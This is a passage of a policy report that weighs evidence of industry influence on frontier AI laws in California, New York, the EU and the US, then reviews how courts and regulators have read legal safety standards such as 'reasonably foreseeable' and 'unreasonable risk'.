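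If commenters had to name their recent donors, officials could give less weight to a nonprofit that repeats its sponsor's argument. Bertrand and colleagues show in a theoretical model that disclosure can reduce the harm in some circumstances. Their data cannot show whether real officials would use the information, and Wagner's work gives some reason to doubt that they would if it only adds to the many documents they already receive. Still, disclosure takes little effort and doesn't drive experts away. It also produces the evidence needed to prove or disprove capture later.

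A public advocate is a person or office that represents consumers, or others whom a rule protects, before an agency. Pierce's example supports having one. None of the 300 million people who benefit from the air quality rule would spend more than $10 defending it, but one cent from each would pay for a $3 million team of lawyers and scientists. There is little direct evidence on public advocates. Daniel Schwarcz's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book offers some from consumer programs in insurance regulation, but that field has its own peculiarities.

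Adding a voice for the public may not be enough, since Haeder and Yackee found no sign that rules changed when public interest groups lobbied the White House alone. Allies seem to help. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* cites the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change their rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of varied kinds of organization. An advocate would also need to be present early, with the right to meet officials and see their data before they publish a proposal, because the agency has usually made its main decisions by the time the public comment period opens.

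## Industry influence on frontier AI rules so far

AI companies and their investors lobbied on frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU, and both states weakened their laws late in the process. To call this capture, we would need to know who asked for each change and whether it harmed the public. Two academic studies have looked at industry influence on AI policy in general, but we can check for it more closely in the drafting histories of individual laws.

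### What interviews and news reports can show

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, several researchers, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the US and Europe. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

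Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Experts brought up advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13 interviews. They brought up academic capture, in which companies influence what researchers study through their money and computing power, in ten, and information management, in which companies choose what to reveal about their models, in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

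Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. Their main fear was that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry made no sense as a concept for "billion-dollar training runs". The interviewees also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, which suggests that it will be hard to agree on the public interest in any particular case.

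Interviews are a sensible way to study private meetings, but these counts measure how many experts noticed a tactic, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The study is also dated. No expert thought companies were trying to change governance structures, a category in which Wei and colleagues include weak federal policies that preempt state ones. Preemption has since become one of the main fights over AI law in the United States.

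*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and hyping a technology, and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing the subject.

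The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 10 of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only about 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Neither figure measures how much lobbying there was, since most of it happens where reporters can't see it. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final list.

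A more serious limit is that the study counts a tactic whether or not it worked. Many of the instances are alleged breaches of copyright, privacy, antitrust or labor law, which may be wrong without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their results are more useful for identifying the arguments that accompany lobbying. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, though an official who repeats such a claim may have believed it before hearing from any lobbyist.

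### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, build in a way to shut it down, and hire independent auditors every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The industry was divided. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal policy instead, Anthropic wrote that the "benefits likely outweigh the costs", and Elon Musk supported it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition.

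Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a very high computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. His worry about smaller models therefore seems unlikely to have been decisive.

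Newsom's wish for evidence before mandates better fits both his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, and SB 53 broadly follows their advice to rely on disclosure. Lobbying may have changed his mind or pushed him toward something he already preferred. The veto also may not have hurt the public, since critics considered the bill's shutdown requirement technically infeasible.

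SB 53 was itself stricter for a time. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that an Assembly committee approved it 9–0 in July 2025 after adding mandatory audits, despite objections from the tech industry. By September 5 the bill no longer required audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 recent amendments. They cut the maximum fine, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models in internal use instead of publishing their assessments.

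There is a reasonable argument for removing the Attorney General's rulemaking power, because an official who could both widen a law and sue companies under it would hold a lot of power. But training methods change quickly, and a definition based on computing power could miss a dangerous model long before the legislature updates it. Newsom had written in his veto message that "adaptability is critical".

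The change to incident reporting is harder to defend. The July draft required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if it could lead to safety risks. The final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. If the state learns of the theft only after somebody is hurt, it has lost the chance to prepare.

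Nobody has said publicly who asked for this edit. Senator Wiener's office attributed the amendments to discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. It said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, an industry group, but it would not explain individual changes. When the San Francisco Public Press requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees and cited an exemption that lets it withhold communications with Wiener or his staff.

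There is better evidence on the whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another group that sponsored the bill, told the same newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He said his group took the companies' concerns seriously and wanted a balance. The final protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

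Some late changes went against the industry's wishes. The legislature gave smaller frontier developers new transparency duties and lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. TechNet and two other trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model, so they do not appear to have dictated that amendment at least. The governor's expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size for a similar reason.

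### New York's rewritten law

New York offers a clearer comparison because its legislature had already passed the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul moved to replace it. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it. In December 2025 Hochul crossed out the entire act and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

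The original act banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even if they earned nothing. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in the negotiations and obtained a new oversight office. They lost the ban, the spending threshold and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, the duty to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt.

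Industry groups had campaigned against the original version of the act. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, who had sponsored the act in the Assembly and was running for Congress. The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the act, and the industry association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. Andrew Gounardes, the sponsor in the state Senate, said of the negotiations that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community".

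The journalist Issie Lapowsky spoke to two people who had read the governor's draft, and one guessed that the political committee had "scared" the governor (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an ...*). That would fit the models in which officials give way to threats, since the attack on Bores showed other politicians what could happen to them if they sponsored such a law. But this is one anonymous person's guess about the governor's motives.

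There is also evidence against this explanation. Hochul's spokesperson said donations have no effect on her decisions, and supporters of the act had donated too. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in about $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's draft went further in the industry's favor than Tech:NYC had wanted, so she probably had some other reason as well. Her stated reason was uniformity. In a statement quoted by IAPP, she said the law creates "a unified benchmark" among the leading tech states. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result for much the same reason.

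Whether removing the ban left the public worse off is debatable. Neither state's law now directly prohibits releasing a dangerous model. But with the ban in place, officials would have had to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk with little settled science to guide them, and they could have blocked useful models by mistake.

Uniformity is a weak reason, however, for dropping the clause on stolen weights, because a company that has already discovered a theft can report it to New York with little extra effort, even if California doesn't require it. Gounardes's office said he had written the clause to close a loophole in California's law and had given it up in the negotiations with Hochul.

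### Brussels and Washington

The evidence on European rules is thinner. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Two of their interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have benefited Mistral, the AI company he had joined. Interviewees also described industry attempts to raise the computing threshold for advanced models. The threshold in the final Act is a tenth of the American one, so industry seems to have had little success with those attempts.

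Birhane and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the Code of Practice, writing that industry took part in the drafting and that successive drafts diluted the Code until protections for human rights became optional. This would be a shift toward industry, and the harm would be weaker protection for human rights. But companies were not the only participants, and independent experts wrote the drafts. Showing that industry caused the change would require tracing it to a company's request and explaining why the drafters accepted it. They may have thought that a code on systemic risk should concentrate on large-scale accidents and misuse.

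The EU's delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems is weak evidence that industry has captured the frontier rules. The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. But the delayed duties mainly concern AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, rather than the most capable models, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned. The delay may still be bad policy, but it could help the public if companies and authorities lacked the technical standards needed to apply the duties sensibly.

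The Trump administration dropped a planned executive order on frontier models on May 21, 2026. On June 2, the president signed a reduced version, which created the voluntary reviews. Lobbying could explain the reduction, but so could a dispute between agencies or the president's dislike of regulation. AI executives had access to him. Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, had given $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, but a donation made a year and a half earlier doesn't show who changed the order.

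Anthropic's draft federal bill is unusual because its authorship is certain. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws, required no license for evaluators, and required the government to go to court to block a model. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported that month.

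The draft shows a developer trying to write the rules that would bind it, but it cannot be a case of capture because Congress has not enacted it. This is ordinary lobbying if legislators examine the text, but dangerous if they adopt it without understanding it. Anthropic changed its position on preemption after outsiders saw the wording, so publicity seems to have had some effect.

### Evidence that does not fit

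*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that federal agencies received in 40 proceedings on AI to test whether companies had captured policy by overloading agencies with technical material. If they had, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. Adjusted for length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

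Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They counted citations, so they would have missed technical claims that companies made without citing a source. They also did not cover private meetings or measure which comments agencies followed. Still, the study is a useful check on the assumption that AI companies dominate every channel of influence.

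Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules as well. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A year earlier, it had written to Newsom that any company complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The later request shows that developers do not always want the weakest possible law. Stigler's theory might explain the request if OpenAI expected stricter rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. But a company may also support a rule because it thinks the rule is right, or because its customers and employees do.

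Anthropic's support for SB 53 raises the same question. The company told the legislature in a letter that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already follow. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had predicted this kind of support, suggesting that large companies may want their existing practices made law so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. The public may still gain from such a law. Anthropic argued that without it, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs, and a legal duty makes that harder.

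OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they would prefer federal rules to state ones. This preference is hard to interpret until there is a specific bill, because a federal law could add duties that no state imposes or replace state laws with weaker ones.

Perhaps the best defense of the narrower laws is that nobody knows enough to write detailed ones. Woodside, who supported SB 53, called its transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" and said that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". On this view, Newsom was right to reject technical mandates that might have become outdated, and California's recommendations of November 2026, which would add state-set standards and independent testing, are the next step in a sensible plan.

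A state that does not know what will go wrong has good reason to avoid telling companies exactly how to build a safe model. But it should also want early reports of stolen weights and near misses, and it should want more insiders to feel safe speaking up. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason for the narrower reporting duties and whistleblower protections. The trade groups gave a different reason, that sensitive information in the state's hands could reach criminals or foreign adversaries. That is a real risk, but the state could reduce it by protecting the reports better.

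### How the cases score

None of these cases passes all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires harm to the public, a policy shift toward industry, and proof that industry caused the shift. In the table, "plausible" means that the first two parts have good support and the third has some. "Possible" means that policy moved toward industry but the harm or the cause is seriously in doubt.

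| Case | Harm to the public | Shift toward industry | Evidence that industry caused it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Disputed, since some duties may have been unworkable | Yes | Heavy lobbying, but developers disagreed and Newsom gave other reasons | Possible |
| SB 53: narrower whistleblower protections | Likely | Yes | A sponsor of the bill confirms pressure from companies | Plausible |
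| SB 53: narrower incident reports | Likely | Yes | Companies joined the talks, but nobody has said who requested the edit | Possible |
| SB 53: loss of the Attorney General's rulemaking power | Unclear | Probably | Same as for incident reports | Possible, but weak |
| RAISE Act: no early report of stolen weights | Likely | Yes | A large campaign and a sponsor's account of pressure, against the governor's denial that donations mattered | Plausible |
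| RAISE Act: no ban on unsafe releases | Disputed | Yes | Same as for stolen weights | Possible |
| EU Code of Practice | Likely if critics are right about human rights | Probably | Industry took part in the drafting | Possible |
| Digital Omnibus delay | Unclear, and mostly outside frontier rules | Yes | Industry had called for simplification | Possible, but weak |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Unclear | Probably | Only the timing and general access to the president | Too little evidence |
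| Anthropic's draft bill | None yet | No change in policy yet | The company wrote the draft | No outcome to judge |

Several of these grades could change if governments released more documents. California's legislature can withhold lawmakers' correspondence, and New York does not disclose details of a governor's negotiations over amendments. Those records could show that a company dictated the clause on stolen weights, or that an official proposed it for their own reasons.

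## How courts and regulators have read "reasonably foreseeable" and similar standards

Companies that fail to get the wording they want in a law have another chance when officials and judges interpret it. Frontier AI laws depend on phrases such as "foreseeable and material risk". Similar phrases have been used in the law on accidents, chemicals, workplaces and consumer products, some for more than a century. Their history gives a fair idea of who interprets a vague safety standard and how long that takes. It also shows that a standard can become much looser or stricter while its text stays the same.

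### Why legislators write standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when officials research what the law should require. They do this before anyone acts if they are writing a rule. A court applying a standard does it afterwards, so companies have to predict what the court will decide. Rules therefore cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

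Suppose it costs $5 million to research and write a detailed rule on storing a dangerous chemical, but only $200,000 to pass a law that requires "reasonable care". Each time a storage question comes up, companies and officials spend $10,000 to look up and apply the rule, or $60,000 on engineers and lawyers to work out what the "reasonable care" standard requires. The rule costs $4.8 million more at the start and saves $50,000 per question, so it breaks even after 96 questions. If only 20 come up, the standard is $3.8 million cheaper overall.

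Kaplow treats a law as a rule if its content is fixed in advance, even if it is detailed. A speed limit can therefore vary with the weather and the type of vehicle and still be a rule. This question of timing is separate from the common complaint that rules are crude because they forbid some harmless conduct and miss some that is dangerous. A standard can also turn into a rule. Once a court has decided that a certain kind of tank is unsafe, every other company knows it, and the first company to go to court has already paid for the research.

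The comparison of costs leaves out how companies and legislators may behave. Under a standard, a company can exaggerate a precaution's cost to argue that the precaution is unreasonable. Legislators may also choose vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones, whatever the cost of applying them later.

### What a careful person has to foresee

The law of negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries developed most of it case by case. They needed to limit liability because a small mistake can set off a long chain of events. In *Polemis* (1921), careless dock workers let a board fall into a ship's hold. It struck a spark that ignited petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have anticipated the spark, but the English Court of Appeal held the ship's charterers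 responsible because the fire was a "direct" result of the carelessness.

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, replaced this test in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961). The case is usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. In October 1951 the ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Two days later, molten metal from the welding set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned.

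The trial judge had found that the crew could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water, so the Privy Council ruled for the ship's charterers. It held that a defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The oil had also clogged the wharf's slipways, but although that damage was foreseeable, it did not make the charterers liable for the fire.

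A defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how the harm will come about or how bad it will be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole, and the explosion badly burned a boy. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemical, which erupted a minute or two afterwards and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable, and the man lost. It could have called his injury a burn from hot liquid, which was a foreseeable result of a splash.

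The two cases are hard to reconcile. A lawyer can make almost any harm foreseeable by describing it broadly enough, or unforeseeable by including every detail. The doctrine does not specify how detailed the description should be, so judges have a lot of freedom to decide.

The Privy Council considered the same fire again in 1966, in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. The owners of two ships damaged at the wharf had brought their own case, and they won because the evidence differed from that in the first case. The wharf's owner had a good reason not to argue in the first case that a fire was foreseeable. Its own manager had let the welding resume, so he might have been expected to foresee the fire too, and under the law of the time any fault on the wharf owner's side would have defeated its claim. The shipowners did not have this problem. The trial judge in their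 case found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances.

The judges in this case also tested foreseeability against what a "properly qualified and alert chief engineer" would have known, so the actual engineer's ignorance was no excuse.

The Privy Council then had to decide whether such a small risk was enough. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had injured a woman on a quiet road outside the ground. Players had hit balls onto that road about six times in 28 years, so another was plainly foreseeable, but the House of Lords held that the club could reasonably ignore such a tiny chance of hitting someone. The Privy Council explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, since stopping the spill would have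 saved his employer money. These cases therefore set no minimum probability for foreseeability. The risk must be real rather than far-fetched, and people must guard against even a small one if doing so is cheap enough.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand had already expressed a similar idea in algebra, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended.

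Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner must take the precautions if B is less than P × L.

Hand gave no figures, but suppose an attendant costs $10 a day and can prevent a sinking that would cost $25,000. In a crowded wartime harbor, where tugs constantly move the barges, the chance of a sinking might be 1 in 1,000 per day. The expected loss is then $25 a day, so the owner should pay for the attendant. At a quiet pier where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2.50 a day, so the owner need not pay for one. The court held that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

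Strictly speaking, P × L should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If an attendant could save the barge only half the time, the comparison in the busy harbor would be between $10 and $12.50.

The formula is much harder to use when the probability P is tiny and the loss L is huge. A precaution might cost $50 million a year and be certain to prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the company should take the precaution. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million and the precaution costs $49 million a year more than it saves. Accidents this rare leave no track record to show which estimate is right, so each side can hire an expert who favors the estimate that helps its case.

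The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent when an accident could do more damage than the company is worth. A company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so even if the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected loss is at most $10 million a year. It saves money by skipping any precaution that costs more. After a disaster, a judge may find it hard to believe that the risk ever looked small. As the Privy Council put it in the first *Wagon Mound* case, "After the event even a fool is wise". A regulator can avoid both problems by acting before the accident, but it still has to estimate how likely the accident is.

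### "Unreasonable risk" in chemicals law

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let the EPA restrict chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk", a phrase the Act did not define. Asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, became the main test of that phrase. The EPA began work on it in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million.

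In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. The court wrote that the word "unreasonable" calls for "a balancing test like that familiar in tort law", which weighs the severity and likelihood of an injury against the harm the regulation does. This is close to the Hand formula. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA also had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The court read this as requiring the agency to start with the mildest option, assess its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the milder one was inadequate. The EPA had compared a ban only with the existing level of regulation.

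By the EPA's figures, the ban as a whole cost roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved. The court looked at each product separately and found much higher figures for some, including $43 million to $76 million per life for asbestos pipe and up to $106 million for shingles. Nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths came from brakes and similar products, where the EPA's case was strongest. But the EPA had not properly examined the possibility, raised in a study it had commissioned, that replacement brakes would cause more deaths on the road.

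The judges were right to ask whether brakes made without asbestos would cause more fatal crashes, because a ban that prevented cancer but caused those crashes might save no lives overall. Their cost figures should be treated with more caution, because the EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, and asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The court criticized the agency for this and refused to let it use the uncounted later lives to justify the expense.

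Rothschild (2024) writes that after the ruling, the EPA never again tried to use its power under TSCA to prohibit a chemical, and that people long considered the law a dead letter. Even if the ban on asbestos shingles went too far, the court's remedy led to 25 years of under-enforcement for chemicals in general.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now has to decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors" (EPA, *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2024). The agency considers costs only later, when it chooses among restrictions. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

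The new law also requires the EPA to study a chemical's "conditions of use", which include the ways people are "reasonably foreseen" to make, use and dispose of it. The agency has a lot of room to decide what counts as reasonably foreseen. It said in 2024 that this takes "both fact and professional judgment", in a statement quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The Biden administration's procedures covered all of a chemical's conditions of use. The next administration proposed narrower procedures, the third set since 2016, which would let the EPA leave out some uses and exposures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*.

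If officials exclude a use of a chemical at the start of a risk evaluation, the EPA cannot find in that evaluation that the use is dangerous, because it makes its findings use by use. In May 2026, for example, it found an unreasonable risk to health from 15 uses of 1,2-dichloroethane, an industrial chemical, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane, Finds Unreasonable Risk of Injury* (2026).

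Courts have pushed the EPA both toward and away from stricter regulation. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the agency to reconsider a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because it had not adequately addressed exposure through waste, wastewater and sewage sludge, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend to* ... explains. The same month, the Ninth Circuit vacated a trial court's finding that typical levels of fluoride in drinking water pose an unreasonable risk. The fluoride dispute began with a 2016 petition to the EPA, according to Bergeson & Campbell, and returned to the trial court ten years later.

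In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride and the agency's finding of unreasonable risk. The case was the first challenge to the type of rule that the 2016 reform requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence and held that the EPA cannot dismiss information in its files without a robust justification. Congress had removed the requirement that defeated the asbestos ban, but judges could still demand a great deal of evidence.

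The EPA did better with a different phrase in the law on cleaning up polluted sites, which lets it list substances that "may present substantial danger". In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld its listing of PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals. The court held that "may" does not require certainty, but that the risk must be "serious and real, not hypothesized", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous ...*. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, welcomes the decision as continuing a principle that courts have accepted for 50 years.

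### Who has to prove that a workplace is safe

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe, so its policy was to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The agency's 1970 statute called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces.

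The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. No opinion won a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens's became the working rule. He wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA must first show that the existing limit more likely than not leaves a "significant" risk. OSHA may use cautious assumptions when the science is unsettled.

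Stevens gave the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, which he said was clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. He left the agency to choose a threshold within that millionfold range. OSHA has since treated his second example almost as a rule, using one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as its benchmark.

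OSHA then estimated the risk and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The Supreme Court's ruling forced it to produce better evidence, but for nine more years employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene. The ruling also influenced other agencies. The Fifth Circuit cited it in the asbestos case when it put the burden on the EPA to show that a product poses an unreasonable risk.

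British law puts the burden on the employer. The Coal Mines Act 1911 excused a mine owner from some safety duties if it was not "reasonably practicable" to meet them. The Court of Appeal interpreted those words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. It held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

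Parliament used the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly all employers. Anyone accused of breaching a duty that uses the phrase must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, added numbers in its guidance, which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally intolerable for workers and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, employers have to reduce the risk until the burden of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

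This test is more demanding than the Hand formula. Suppose an accident that would kill ten people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The expected loss is £2,000 a year, so the Hand formula would not require a precaution that costs more than that. The British regulator has not defined gross disproportion exactly, but its guidance mentions factors of up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. An employer would therefore have to spend up to £6,000 a year if the factor were 3, or £20,000 if it were 10.

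The European Commission thought even this was too lenient and argued that EU law made employers responsible for all harm to their workers. The EU's Court of Justice rejected its case in 2007, so the test has stayed much the same for over 75 years. The test may have lasted partly because employers can make the required comparison themselves, without waiting for an agency to study every hazard.

### How far ahead to look

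Manufacturers may have to consider people who ignore the instructions. The EU's first Machinery Directive, from 1989, required them to consider "uses which could reasonably be expected". Its 2006 replacement requires them to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The change made the duty more explicit and, if anything, stricter.

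Engineers supplied most of the detail about what counts as foreseeable. The international standard ISO 12100 lists examples of behavior that designers should foresee, including carelessness, reflex reactions when a machine malfunctions, taking the easiest way to do a job, and pressure to keep the machine running. The last two are particularly useful because they give designers reason to expect that workers will remove a guard that slows them down. Under EU law, if a maker follows an officially recognized standard, authorities presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

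Manufacturers' staff sit on the committees that write these standards because they understand the machines best. This gives companies a chance to define their own duties in a setting that few outsiders follow. For decades outsiders usually had to buy the standards to read them, until the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

American environmental law has narrowed how far ahead officials must look. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, though it does not forbid harmful projects. The original act did not mention foreseeable effects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations requiring agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" indirect effects, and Congress added the phrase to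 the statute in 2023.

The council at first told agencies to analyze the worst case when important information was missing. In 1986 it dropped this duty and instead defined reasonably foreseeable effects to include catastrophes of low probability, provided that the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not "pure conjecture". This is a sensible way to handle a tiny P, because it requires good evidence that a disaster could happen but not a reliable estimate of how often. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025.

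In the same year, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The board's environmental study ran to about 3,600 pages, but a lower court held that the board should have examined more closely the drilling that the railroad would encourage and the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable.

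There are good arguments for the decision. The board doesn't regulate drilling or refineries, and a duty to trace every consequence could delay useful projects for years. But each project may now go through its own review without anyone studying the projects' combined effect. The court read the 55-year-old law more narrowly than many lower courts had, without deciding that any of the effects were unforeseeable.

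### Reasonable data security and LabMD

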